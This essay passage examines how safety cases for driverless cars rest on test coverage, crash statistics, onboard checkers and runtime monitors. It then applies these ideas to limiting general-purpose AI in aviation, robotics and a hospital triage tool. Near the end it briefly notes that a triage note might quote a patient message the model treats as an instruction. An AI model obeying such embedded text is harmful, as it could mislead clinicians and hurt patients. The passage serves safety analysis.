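If developers can't show that the training data covers the operating domain, a safety argument can rest on tests that do. The operating domain still has to be defined, because testers can't cover "every condition" without a list of conditions. The test scenes also have to be new to the model, so a scene that the car failed no longer works as a test once the developer has trained on it.

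The test scenes also can't come from the fleet's own triggers, because the hidden pedestrians missing from the training set would then be missing from the tests too. Police crash reports and staged scenes are better sources because they don't depend on what the car detected.

The reviewers should be independent too, which can be hard to arrange in a small industry. The engineering firm Edge Case spent three months reviewing the safety case of Aurora, which runs driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, according to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*. The firm checked a sample of the evidence and found the case well structured. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Aurora says he had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings.

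Even with independent scenes and reviewers, a developer who sees no failures in n tests can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 200 heavy-rain crossings, the limit is 1.5 per cent. If the fleet meets 10,000 such crossings a year, a failure rate at that limit would mean 150 failures a year. To lower the limit to one failure a year, the taxi would have to pass 30,000 tests in that cell alone.

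A test set can also miss whole kinds of weakness. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examined two public end-to-end models, LEAD and SimLingo, which had scored 94.70 and 85.07 on Bench2Drive, a standard set of simulated drives. It added 100 routes with roadworks, jaywalking pedestrians and people hidden behind vehicles or buildings, all in simulated towns from the training set. The scores fell to 39.95 and 41.00. In one stormy night scene, LEAD's camera showed a running child for 1.2 seconds before the car hit the child at 21 km/h.

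Sahu and colleagues picked difficult situations, so the lower scores don't measure ordinary driving. But roadworks and jaywalkers are common, and the high scores on the older test had not predicted these failures. All three of LEAD's red-light violations and four of SimLingo's six happened in clear daylight, the conditions a developer worried about weather would be least likely to check.

### Measuring what the tests cover

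Developers can try to measure how much of the domain their tests reach. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can list every driving situation, and proposes that test cases cover the essential ones in the design. In *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tu, Suo and colleagues aim to divide the possible versions of a scenario into safe, unsafe and unknown regions without using bins like those in the taxi's grid, because the number of bins grows too quickly.

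Nuro, which makes the driving system for a planned Uber robotaxi, has built a programme around such coverage. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) illustrates one step, generating a synthetic scene from a plain-language description to fill a gap in coverage. A Nuro job advertisement lists other parts of the programme: a hierarchy of scenarios, statistical inference from test sets, and synthetic reconstructions of accidents.

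To fill gaps, Nuro first has to find them. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, describe a cheap way to do it, tested on 90,000 short scenes from an autonomous fleet. They took 68 types of conflict from a large American study of human driving, such as a turn across another vehicle's path, and labelled the scenes in three steps:

1. Software designed by experts labelled 10,000 scenes.
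2. A VLM trained on those labels labelled the other 80,000.
3. A small network learned to predict the VLM's labels from numbers that the car's perception system had already computed.

The small network takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the VLM and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. The network scored 0.80 and the VLM 0.84 on a measure that balances false alarms against misses, where 1 is perfect.

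This makes it practical to count conflicts across a fleet, but the count depends on the car itself, because onboard signals such as hard braking picked out the scenes and the network works from the car's own perception. If the car didn't detect a cyclist and didn't brake, the near miss probably won't appear in the count. The 68 types cover how paths meet but not weather or light, so a developer would also need the taxi's grid.

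### Between two tested conditions

Tests sample a finite number of conditions, and a car can pass in clear weather and in thick fog but fail in light fog. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, address this with formal verification, which computes a limit on what a network can do across a whole set of inputs. They took pairs of images from the same spot in the CARLA simulator, one clear and one foggy, dark or lit by a low sun, and blended them:

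image(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear), with s anywhere from 0 to 1

The method, called bound propagation, passes this entire range through the network layer by layer and returns a range that must contain the steering output. Ghalan and colleagues then calculated how much steering error would push the car out of its lane, where it had 67 centimetres to spare on each side, and checked whether the average error along the road could exceed that amount.

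They trained four small networks that only steered, at a constant 20 mph. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban main road, they trained one network on clear images alone and another on images from all four conditions. The method's verdict matched the simulated drives in 10 of 12 cases, excluding the clear-weather cases, where there was nothing to compute. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the method did not certify it, because the calculation allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to vary from one spot to the next.

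On the main road, the clear-trained network's computed error was 0.69 of the limit in full-strength fog but 1.01 at 41 per cent strength. In low sun it was 0.37 of the limit at full strength and 1.87 at 60 per cent. Ghalan and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence of failures between the test cases. They are right to be cautious, because nobody has driven the intermediate strengths, and in the simulated drives at full strength the car left its lane on every attempt even though the computed error was within the limit.

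The largest of the four networks had about 102,000 neurons. The calculation requires more computation as networks grow, and commercial driving models are far larger. Ghalan and colleagues couldn't apply the method to rain because CARLA renders it with random elements. A developer could perhaps verify a small backup network this way, but not a model with billions of parameters.

### Crash rates from driverless service

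A fleet that already drives without people can point to its crash record. Waymo has published the largest one. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the crashes on these miles with a human benchmark:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
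|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because American drivers leave about 32 per cent of injury crashes unreported. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. It measures crashed vehicles per mile because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting each human crash once would understate the human crash rate relative to Waymo's.

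Independent work supports the direction of the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own page reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin, but that figure covers a different outcome and a period that runs 18 months longer.

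Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by crash type. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, Waymo had 12 at intersections, compared with an expected 241 for human drivers, and 34 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 57. The comparison covers only surface streets, doesn't adjust for time of day, and combines all software releases. Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall and that it has too few miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

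Crash counts also leave out some harm. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece, gives examples such as blocking ambulances and passing school buses. In July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

### 200,000 miles in snow

Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles without a driver, 0.1 per cent of them in snow, and has no injury crash in the snow. That makes 200,000 miles of snow. If the true rate is r crashes per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−r × m). The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5 per cent of the time is

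r = 3 / 200,000 = 15 per million miles, or 1,500 per 100 million

American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so the record can't rule out a fatal-crash rate in snow more than a thousand times the human average. More common outcomes help, but not enough:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Crashes human drivers would have in 200,000 miles | Upper limit for the fleet, compared with humans |
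|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash (national average) | 0.012 | 0.002 | about 1,250 times |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.04 | 71 times |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 0.3 | 9 times |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.75 | 4 times |

The last three human rates come from Waymo's benchmark for cities with almost no snow. People probably crash more often in snow, so the true multiples are somewhat lower. A clean record in snow contains very little information, and it doesn't suggest that the fleet drives badly there. Bringing the limit for fatal crashes down to the human average would take about 250 million miles in snow, or 250 billion miles in total if 0.1 per cent of them are in snow. Even with no fatal crash in its 200 million miles, the fleet's overall limit would be 1.5 per 100 million, slightly above the human average.

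A new entrant has the same problem in all weather. Nuro drove 157,561 test miles in California in 2025, and the human drivers on board took over 244 times, according to *New CA DMV Numbers* (2026), a press release from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes Uber's plans. At Waymo's benchmark rate for San Francisco, human drivers would have about one injury crash in that distance, so Nuro needs an argument other than test mileage for its first driverless trips.

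### A second system that checks the first

The developer can accept that the driving model will sometimes fail and add a checker to catch the failures. Waymo, for example, calls its onboard validation layer a "hard backstop". If the checker is simple, engineers can test it thoroughly, and the safety argument no longer depends on knowing everything the driving model learned.

However, Waymo's checker is not simple. Waymo describes it as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A learned checker raises the same question of whether its training data cover the operating domain. Waymo's post doesn't report how often the checker steps in or how many dangerous paths it misses, so its presence is evidence of a sound design but not of a particular level of safety.

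The benefit of a checker also depends on how independent it is of the driving model. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 miles and the checker misses 1 per cent of dangerous paths. If their failures are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million miles. Suppose instead that half of the dangerous paths arise because perception missed a pedestrian, and the checker relies on the same perception. All of those get through, and the rate rises to about once in 200,000 miles.

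Different software can reduce this overlap. In its safety report, NVIDIA describes an architecture with diversity and redundancy in computers, sensors and software. One option is to run a classical modular stack beside a network that reasons about the scene, with an arbiter that decides which one drives. The classical stack has a smaller job, such as slowing down and stopping safely, and its pedestrian detector can have its own dataset sorted by condition. This keeps the link between training data and operating domain for the part of the system that has to work when the rest fails.

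The arbiter becomes the weak point because it has to detect when the network can't handle a situation, and a network can be confident and wrong, as in the umbrella example. Handing over control can also cause harm, since a car that stops whenever its confidence is low may block an ambulance.

### Releasing the car one step at a time

Developers can also limit how much harm a wrong judgement does by opening a service in stages. Waymo opened its Houston and Dallas services to invited riders in February 2026 and to everyone in August. In July it announced it would soon drive without a specialist behind the wheel in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, at first only for employees. In Dallas, driverless testing on freeways is the last step before Waymo takes riders on them. Nuro began driverless tests in the Bay Area in November 2026 and plans to offer rides to employees next and to the public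 in early 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

A staged rollout exposes fewer people to errors that the tests missed, and shows the developer situations it hadn't thought of. A few months of rides reveal frequent problems, such as awkward pick-ups, but almost nothing about serious crashes. Weather is also harder to introduce gradually than new cities, because Waymo can decide when to open in Denver but not when it snows there.

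The car therefore has to detect whether it is still inside its operating domain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) shows how this could work for a car that parks itself. The method starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, traces the conditions that cause it, and gives each condition a measurable range. Heavy rain, for instance, begins at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst class of fog begins when visibility drops below 60 metres. While the car drives, a Bayesian network (a model that combines probabilities) uses the current measurements to estimate how reliable the detector is, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.

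The monitor, like the grid, would not account for the umbrella. Its limits also need evidence. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use decision trees to refine the limits from simulated drives, but one pair of the resulting rules appears to be backwards. For fast driving in rain, the rules accept fog values below about 2,600 and reject higher ones. Their table defines fog by metres of visibility, so lower values mean thicker fog, which the rules would accept. An engineer can spot such a rule because it is written down, which is a good reason to prefer limits that people can read.

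### The revised argument

None of the four replacements is enough alone, but they cover different weaknesses. For the taxi, the argument might look like this:

- Claim: the taxi poses no unreasonable risk in its stated domain.
  - The taxi stays inside the domain or leaves it safely.
    - Evidence: a written list of conditions; staged exits, such as sudden fog, that test the monitor and the fallback.
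  - The taxi drives safely in the listed conditions.
    - Evidence: tests in every cell, with scenes from outside the fleet's triggers; a failure limit for each cell.
  - The checker or the fallback catches most remaining failures.
    - Evidence: deliberately faulty paths fed to the checker; a count of the failures it shares with the driving model.
  - Experience on the road agrees with the tests.
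    - Evidence: crashes and near misses at each step of release, broken down by condition, with the miles driven in each.
  - The tests looked in the right places, and still do after each update. **This branch needs knowledge of the training data.**
    - Evidence: a list of conditions with few training examples; a record of what changed in the training mix; a search for test scenes in the training set.

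The last branch is needed because a developer cannot test every cell thoroughly. Suppose the developer can run 5,000 staged tests. Spread over the 165 cells, that is about 30 each, and 30 tests without a failure limit the failure rate in a cell only to about 10 per cent. If the training records show ten cells with almost no examples, the developer can run 300 tests in each of those and, if there are no failures, lower the limit there to about 1 per cent. The other cells then get about 13 tests each, which is reasonable only if the training records are a good guide to where the failures are.

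Ghalan and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence that gaps in training data can help predict where a driving system will fail. On two roads, their networks trained only in clear conditions left the lane in five of the six combinations of road and condition that they had never trained on. The networks trained on all four conditions passed all six. The second group was also larger, which may account for part of the difference. The clear-trained network drove well in fog on the highway, so a gap in the training data is a reason to test there first, but not proof that the system will fail there.

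Updates need the same guidance because crash data come too late. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death in 271 million miles. A new release that was ten times worse would still have a one-in-three chance of no such crash in its first 10 million miles. Injury crashes would reveal a large change sooner. At Waymo's current rate, there would be about 7 in 10 million miles, and a release that doubled the rate would have about 13, but the six or so additional injury crashes would already have happened.

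A developer that knows an update added a million motorway clips and halved the weight of rainy ones can test the system in rain before release. If it knew only that the average error fell, it would have to repeat every test or guess which ones to repeat.

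## What does this imply for limiting where general-purpose AI systems are used?

Developers of driving systems lost the link between training data and operating domain because training on broad data worked well enough without it. This happened even though driving should be one of the easier places to keep a learned system within stated limits. The task is physical and well understood, engineers share a vocabulary for roads and weather, police count crashes, and regulators can take a vehicle off the road.

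Most uses of general-purpose models have fewer of these advantages. A company that builds a chatbot for tenants has no standard list of the situations tenants get into, and nobody counts the cases in which someone loses a home because of bad advice. Often the training data was never linked to a particular use, because the developer trains the model before anyone has chosen one. The driving case therefore suggests that it will be hard to limit such systems by their training data. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of limit, because driving leaves unusually little time to catch errors. A car has about two seconds to stop for a pedestrian, while a person can often check a chatbot's answer before it is used.

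### Aircraft

In aviation, EASA's non-binding concept paper of March 2024 sets the operating limits of learned systems in two layers. The *operational domain* describes the conditions for the whole AI-based system, such as weather and geography. The ODD refines these conditions for the part that contains the learned model, and guides the choice of training data and the monitoring of data in operation. Kaakai and Adibhatla describe a similar allocation, in which each layer of the design gets its own portion of the domain.

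EASA also describes limits on what a system can control. In one example, an AI system that manages altitude has access only to the aircraft's flaps, thrust, horizontal surfaces and autopilot. Within that set, it might manage only speed during cruise but much more during the initial climb.

The applicant defines the operating domain, and the authority decides whether the evidence supports it. For models trained on labelled examples, EASA will at first accept only uses below the two highest criticality levels for airborne software and hardware. EASA's guidance covers only models that do not change after approval.

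In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, reports that EASA thinks no one can certify artificial general intelligence today, but would accept off-the-shelf language models under strict limits on criticality. The post also reports that EASA calls the operating domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace a learned system's output to a written rule, so they show that it occurred within declared boundaries.

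If the post is right, EASA's practical answer to undocumented pretraining is to limit how much harm the model could do. A company that buys a language model can't choose its training data to fit the operating domain, as the developer of a runway detector can. Developers still have to work out the domain themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that they get no further guidance on defining the concepts EASA requires, and proposes a framework for doing so.

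### Robots

Robot developers also build on foundation models, and their robots work in widely varying settings. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes that exhaustive testing before release becomes infeasible as these models are used in more kinds of physical setting. It adds that certification often assumes the same input always gives the same output, which is typically untrue of these models.

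*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) places the limit in a small safety module outside the large model. In its framework, FEARL, a large controller built on pretrained models processes rich inputs, such as images and instructions, and the safety module produces the final action. The module receives simple signals, such as lidar distances or the robot's position, and a short list of numbers from the controller that summarises the context. Because the module is small, the researchers could prove that it obeys rules such as collision avoidance across large regions of its inputs, for every value the context numbers can take. They also moved an indoor navigation system to a physical robot without retraining it.

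The certified region of inputs serves as the operating domain here, and the safety module enforces it at every step. The proof doesn't depend on what the controller learned, so undocumented pretraining doesn't weaken it. But it covers only hazards that simple signals can reveal. For example, a safety module can use lidar distance to stop a robot from hitting a child, but not from handing the child a knife.

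*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes that language-model systems adopt this separation. According to the paper, these systems increasingly have layers of safety checks but typically lack "certified operating regions" and a verified fallback with exact conditions for switching to it. The monitor that decides when to switch is hard to build for text. A learned monitor would need its own assurance and its own operating domain, which is why Christensen and colleagues kept learned detectors out of their method.

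### Models without a fixed task

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) applies the idea of an operating domain to general models such as GPT-3 and Claude. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of such a model without a stated domain, because the model has too many possible uses. Aviation authorities approve a particular design under specific requirements, rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

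Khlaaf's version of the domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise (such as training data or the user interface), protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the organisation's assets. Developers and auditors work through the categories for one application and rate each hazard by severity and probability. They have to enforce the result themselves, or persuade a customer or regulator to do it.

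The categories help an assessor identify who could be hurt, but an engineer can't count them in a dataset the way one can count clips of rain. Khlaaf also leaves estimating probabilities outside the paper's scope and calls it an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

Under medical-device law, regulators have long assessed a product for the intended use its manufacturer states. This restricts the manufacturer's claims more than clinicians' practice, because clinicians can often use a device for other purposes. A foundation model has no intended use in this sense until somebody builds it into a product. The same problem arises in a safety case. The taxi's developer could claim that the taxi was safe in one stated domain, but the developer of a general model has no such domain to put in the top-level claim.

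### Three limits on a triage tool

A developer or customer can limit a learned system's use to what its training data covered, what someone has tested, or what the surrounding system allows. Suppose a hospital buys a general language model for its emergency department. A nurse types a note about each arriving patient, and the model summarizes it and suggests an urgency from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). The supplier describes the pretraining data only by broad type.

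| Basis of the limit | What the hospital would do | Available with undocumented training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Training coverage | Use the tool only for complaints that were common in the training data | No |
| Tests | Use it only for groups of patients whose notes it handled well | Yes, for the tested version |
| Surrounding system | Let only certain notes in and only certain outputs out | Yes, but the checks can't judge what a note means |

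The hospital might try to justify the first limit by fine-tuning the model on 40,000 of its old notes, which it can sort by complaint. But a gap in those notes is weaker evidence of a gap in the model's training than an empty cell was for the taxi. Even if the hospital has never treated a snake bite, the model may have learned about snake bites from thousands of web pages, some of them wrong.

Testing is easier for the hospital than for a car fleet in one way, because the hospital keeps every note along with the diagnosis that followed, while cars discard most of what they record. The diagnosis also doesn't depend on the model. Suppose one patient in 200 has a stroke. A random sample of 2,000 notes would contain about 10 strokes. If the model rates all 10 as urgent, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than 26 per cent of strokes. If the hospital uses diagnosis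 records to pick out 300 stroke patients and the model misses none, the limit falls to 1 per cent. In a department with 100,000 patients a year, that lowers the upper limit on missed strokes from 130 a year to 5. The hospital's archive is too small to test the model this way on conditions it sees only twice a year.

These results hold for one version of the model. If the supplier hosts the model and updates it, the hospital has to get a fixed version or repeat the tests. The hospital also lacks the training records that helped the taxi's developer decide where to test hardest, so it would have to use its own history of triage mistakes.

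The third limit requires no knowledge of the model. Software can look up the patient's age in the hospital's records and give the model only notes about adults that a nurse wrote in English at the triage desk. It can discard any output that isn't a number from 1 to 5 and a short summary. A fixed rule can raise the urgency whenever blood oxygen is below a set level, whatever the model suggests. If a check fails, the nurse triages the patient without the tool, which is a much gentler fallback than stopping a car in traffic.

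The nurse is also part of the surrounding system. Suppose the model rates 1,000 patients a year too low and the fixed rules catch 600 of them. If nurses choose a level before they see the model's, they might catch 320 of the other 400 and miss 80. If they see the model's level first and usually accept it, they might catch only 80 and miss 320. Having nurses choose first is safer but saves them little time, so a busy department will be tempted to show them the model's level first.

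EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, draws a similar line for AI tools in aviation. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need qualification if people rely on those outputs without such checks. The paper also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Inputs with no agreed conditions

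One objection is that a driving domain can be described by attributes such as road type and weather, while language has no agreed equivalent. A triage note might be hard because of an unusual abbreviation, a patient who plays down pain or a relative's muddled account, and no standard lists these factors. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) says that specifying the domain is often not trivial, and its example shows how narrow a task may have to be. A language model counts the coin flips described in a text, and the domain is texts with at most two flips. Few real documents have an attribute so easy to count.

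The objection is right about language in general, but the hospital only has to describe the notes it lets through. It can do that using the patient's age, the note's author and the time of arrival, which its records already contain. It doesn't have to list everything a note might say, just as the taxi's developer hadn't listed everything the taxi might meet on the road, including umbrellas. Some risks will get past any such check. For example, a note might quote a patient's message that the model treats as an instruction. The fixed output format then limits the error to a wrong number or a misleading summary, which can still hurt a patient.

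### Uses that drift

People also move systems into new settings. A ward might start using the triage tool for discharge letters because it writes good summaries. The hospital can make this difficult by giving staff no free text box, but it can't control another hospital that buys the same model. The limit therefore applies to the hospital's tool rather than to the model. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) fits this view, arguing that any piece of software has an operating domain because of its design, and that each configuration of a system covers part of the whole. On that account, the triage tool is one configuration of a much broader model, and the hospital can test and restrict it without first determining what the model can do elsewhere.

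A stated limit may also have no mechanism to enforce it. American regulators are still investigating whether Tesla's software detects when its cameras can't see well enough, even though a car can measure glare and fog far more easily than a language model can detect an unsuitable question. For general models, the limit is often a sentence in the terms of use, and a provider selling access to a general interface may be unable to tell a real triage note from an exam question about one.

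Aviation authorities have more power to limit use because applicants need their approval. EASA suggests they ask each applicant what the system should not be used for and how the applicant will detect misuse after deployment. A hospital could put both questions in its purchase contract and log every attempt to bypass the checks.

This works because the triage tool is narrow. A general assistant that reads email, writes code and answers medical questions is useful because it accepts almost any input, so its developer can't filter inputs the way the hospital does. Khlaaf's approach would require an assessment for every use, and the developer doesn't know all the uses. The developer can still restrict which accounts the assistant can open and which payments it can make, just as EASA's altitude system can reach only some of the aircraft's controls. But these limits don't protect a parent who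 gets a wrong answer about a child's fever, because the assistant needs no special access to give one.
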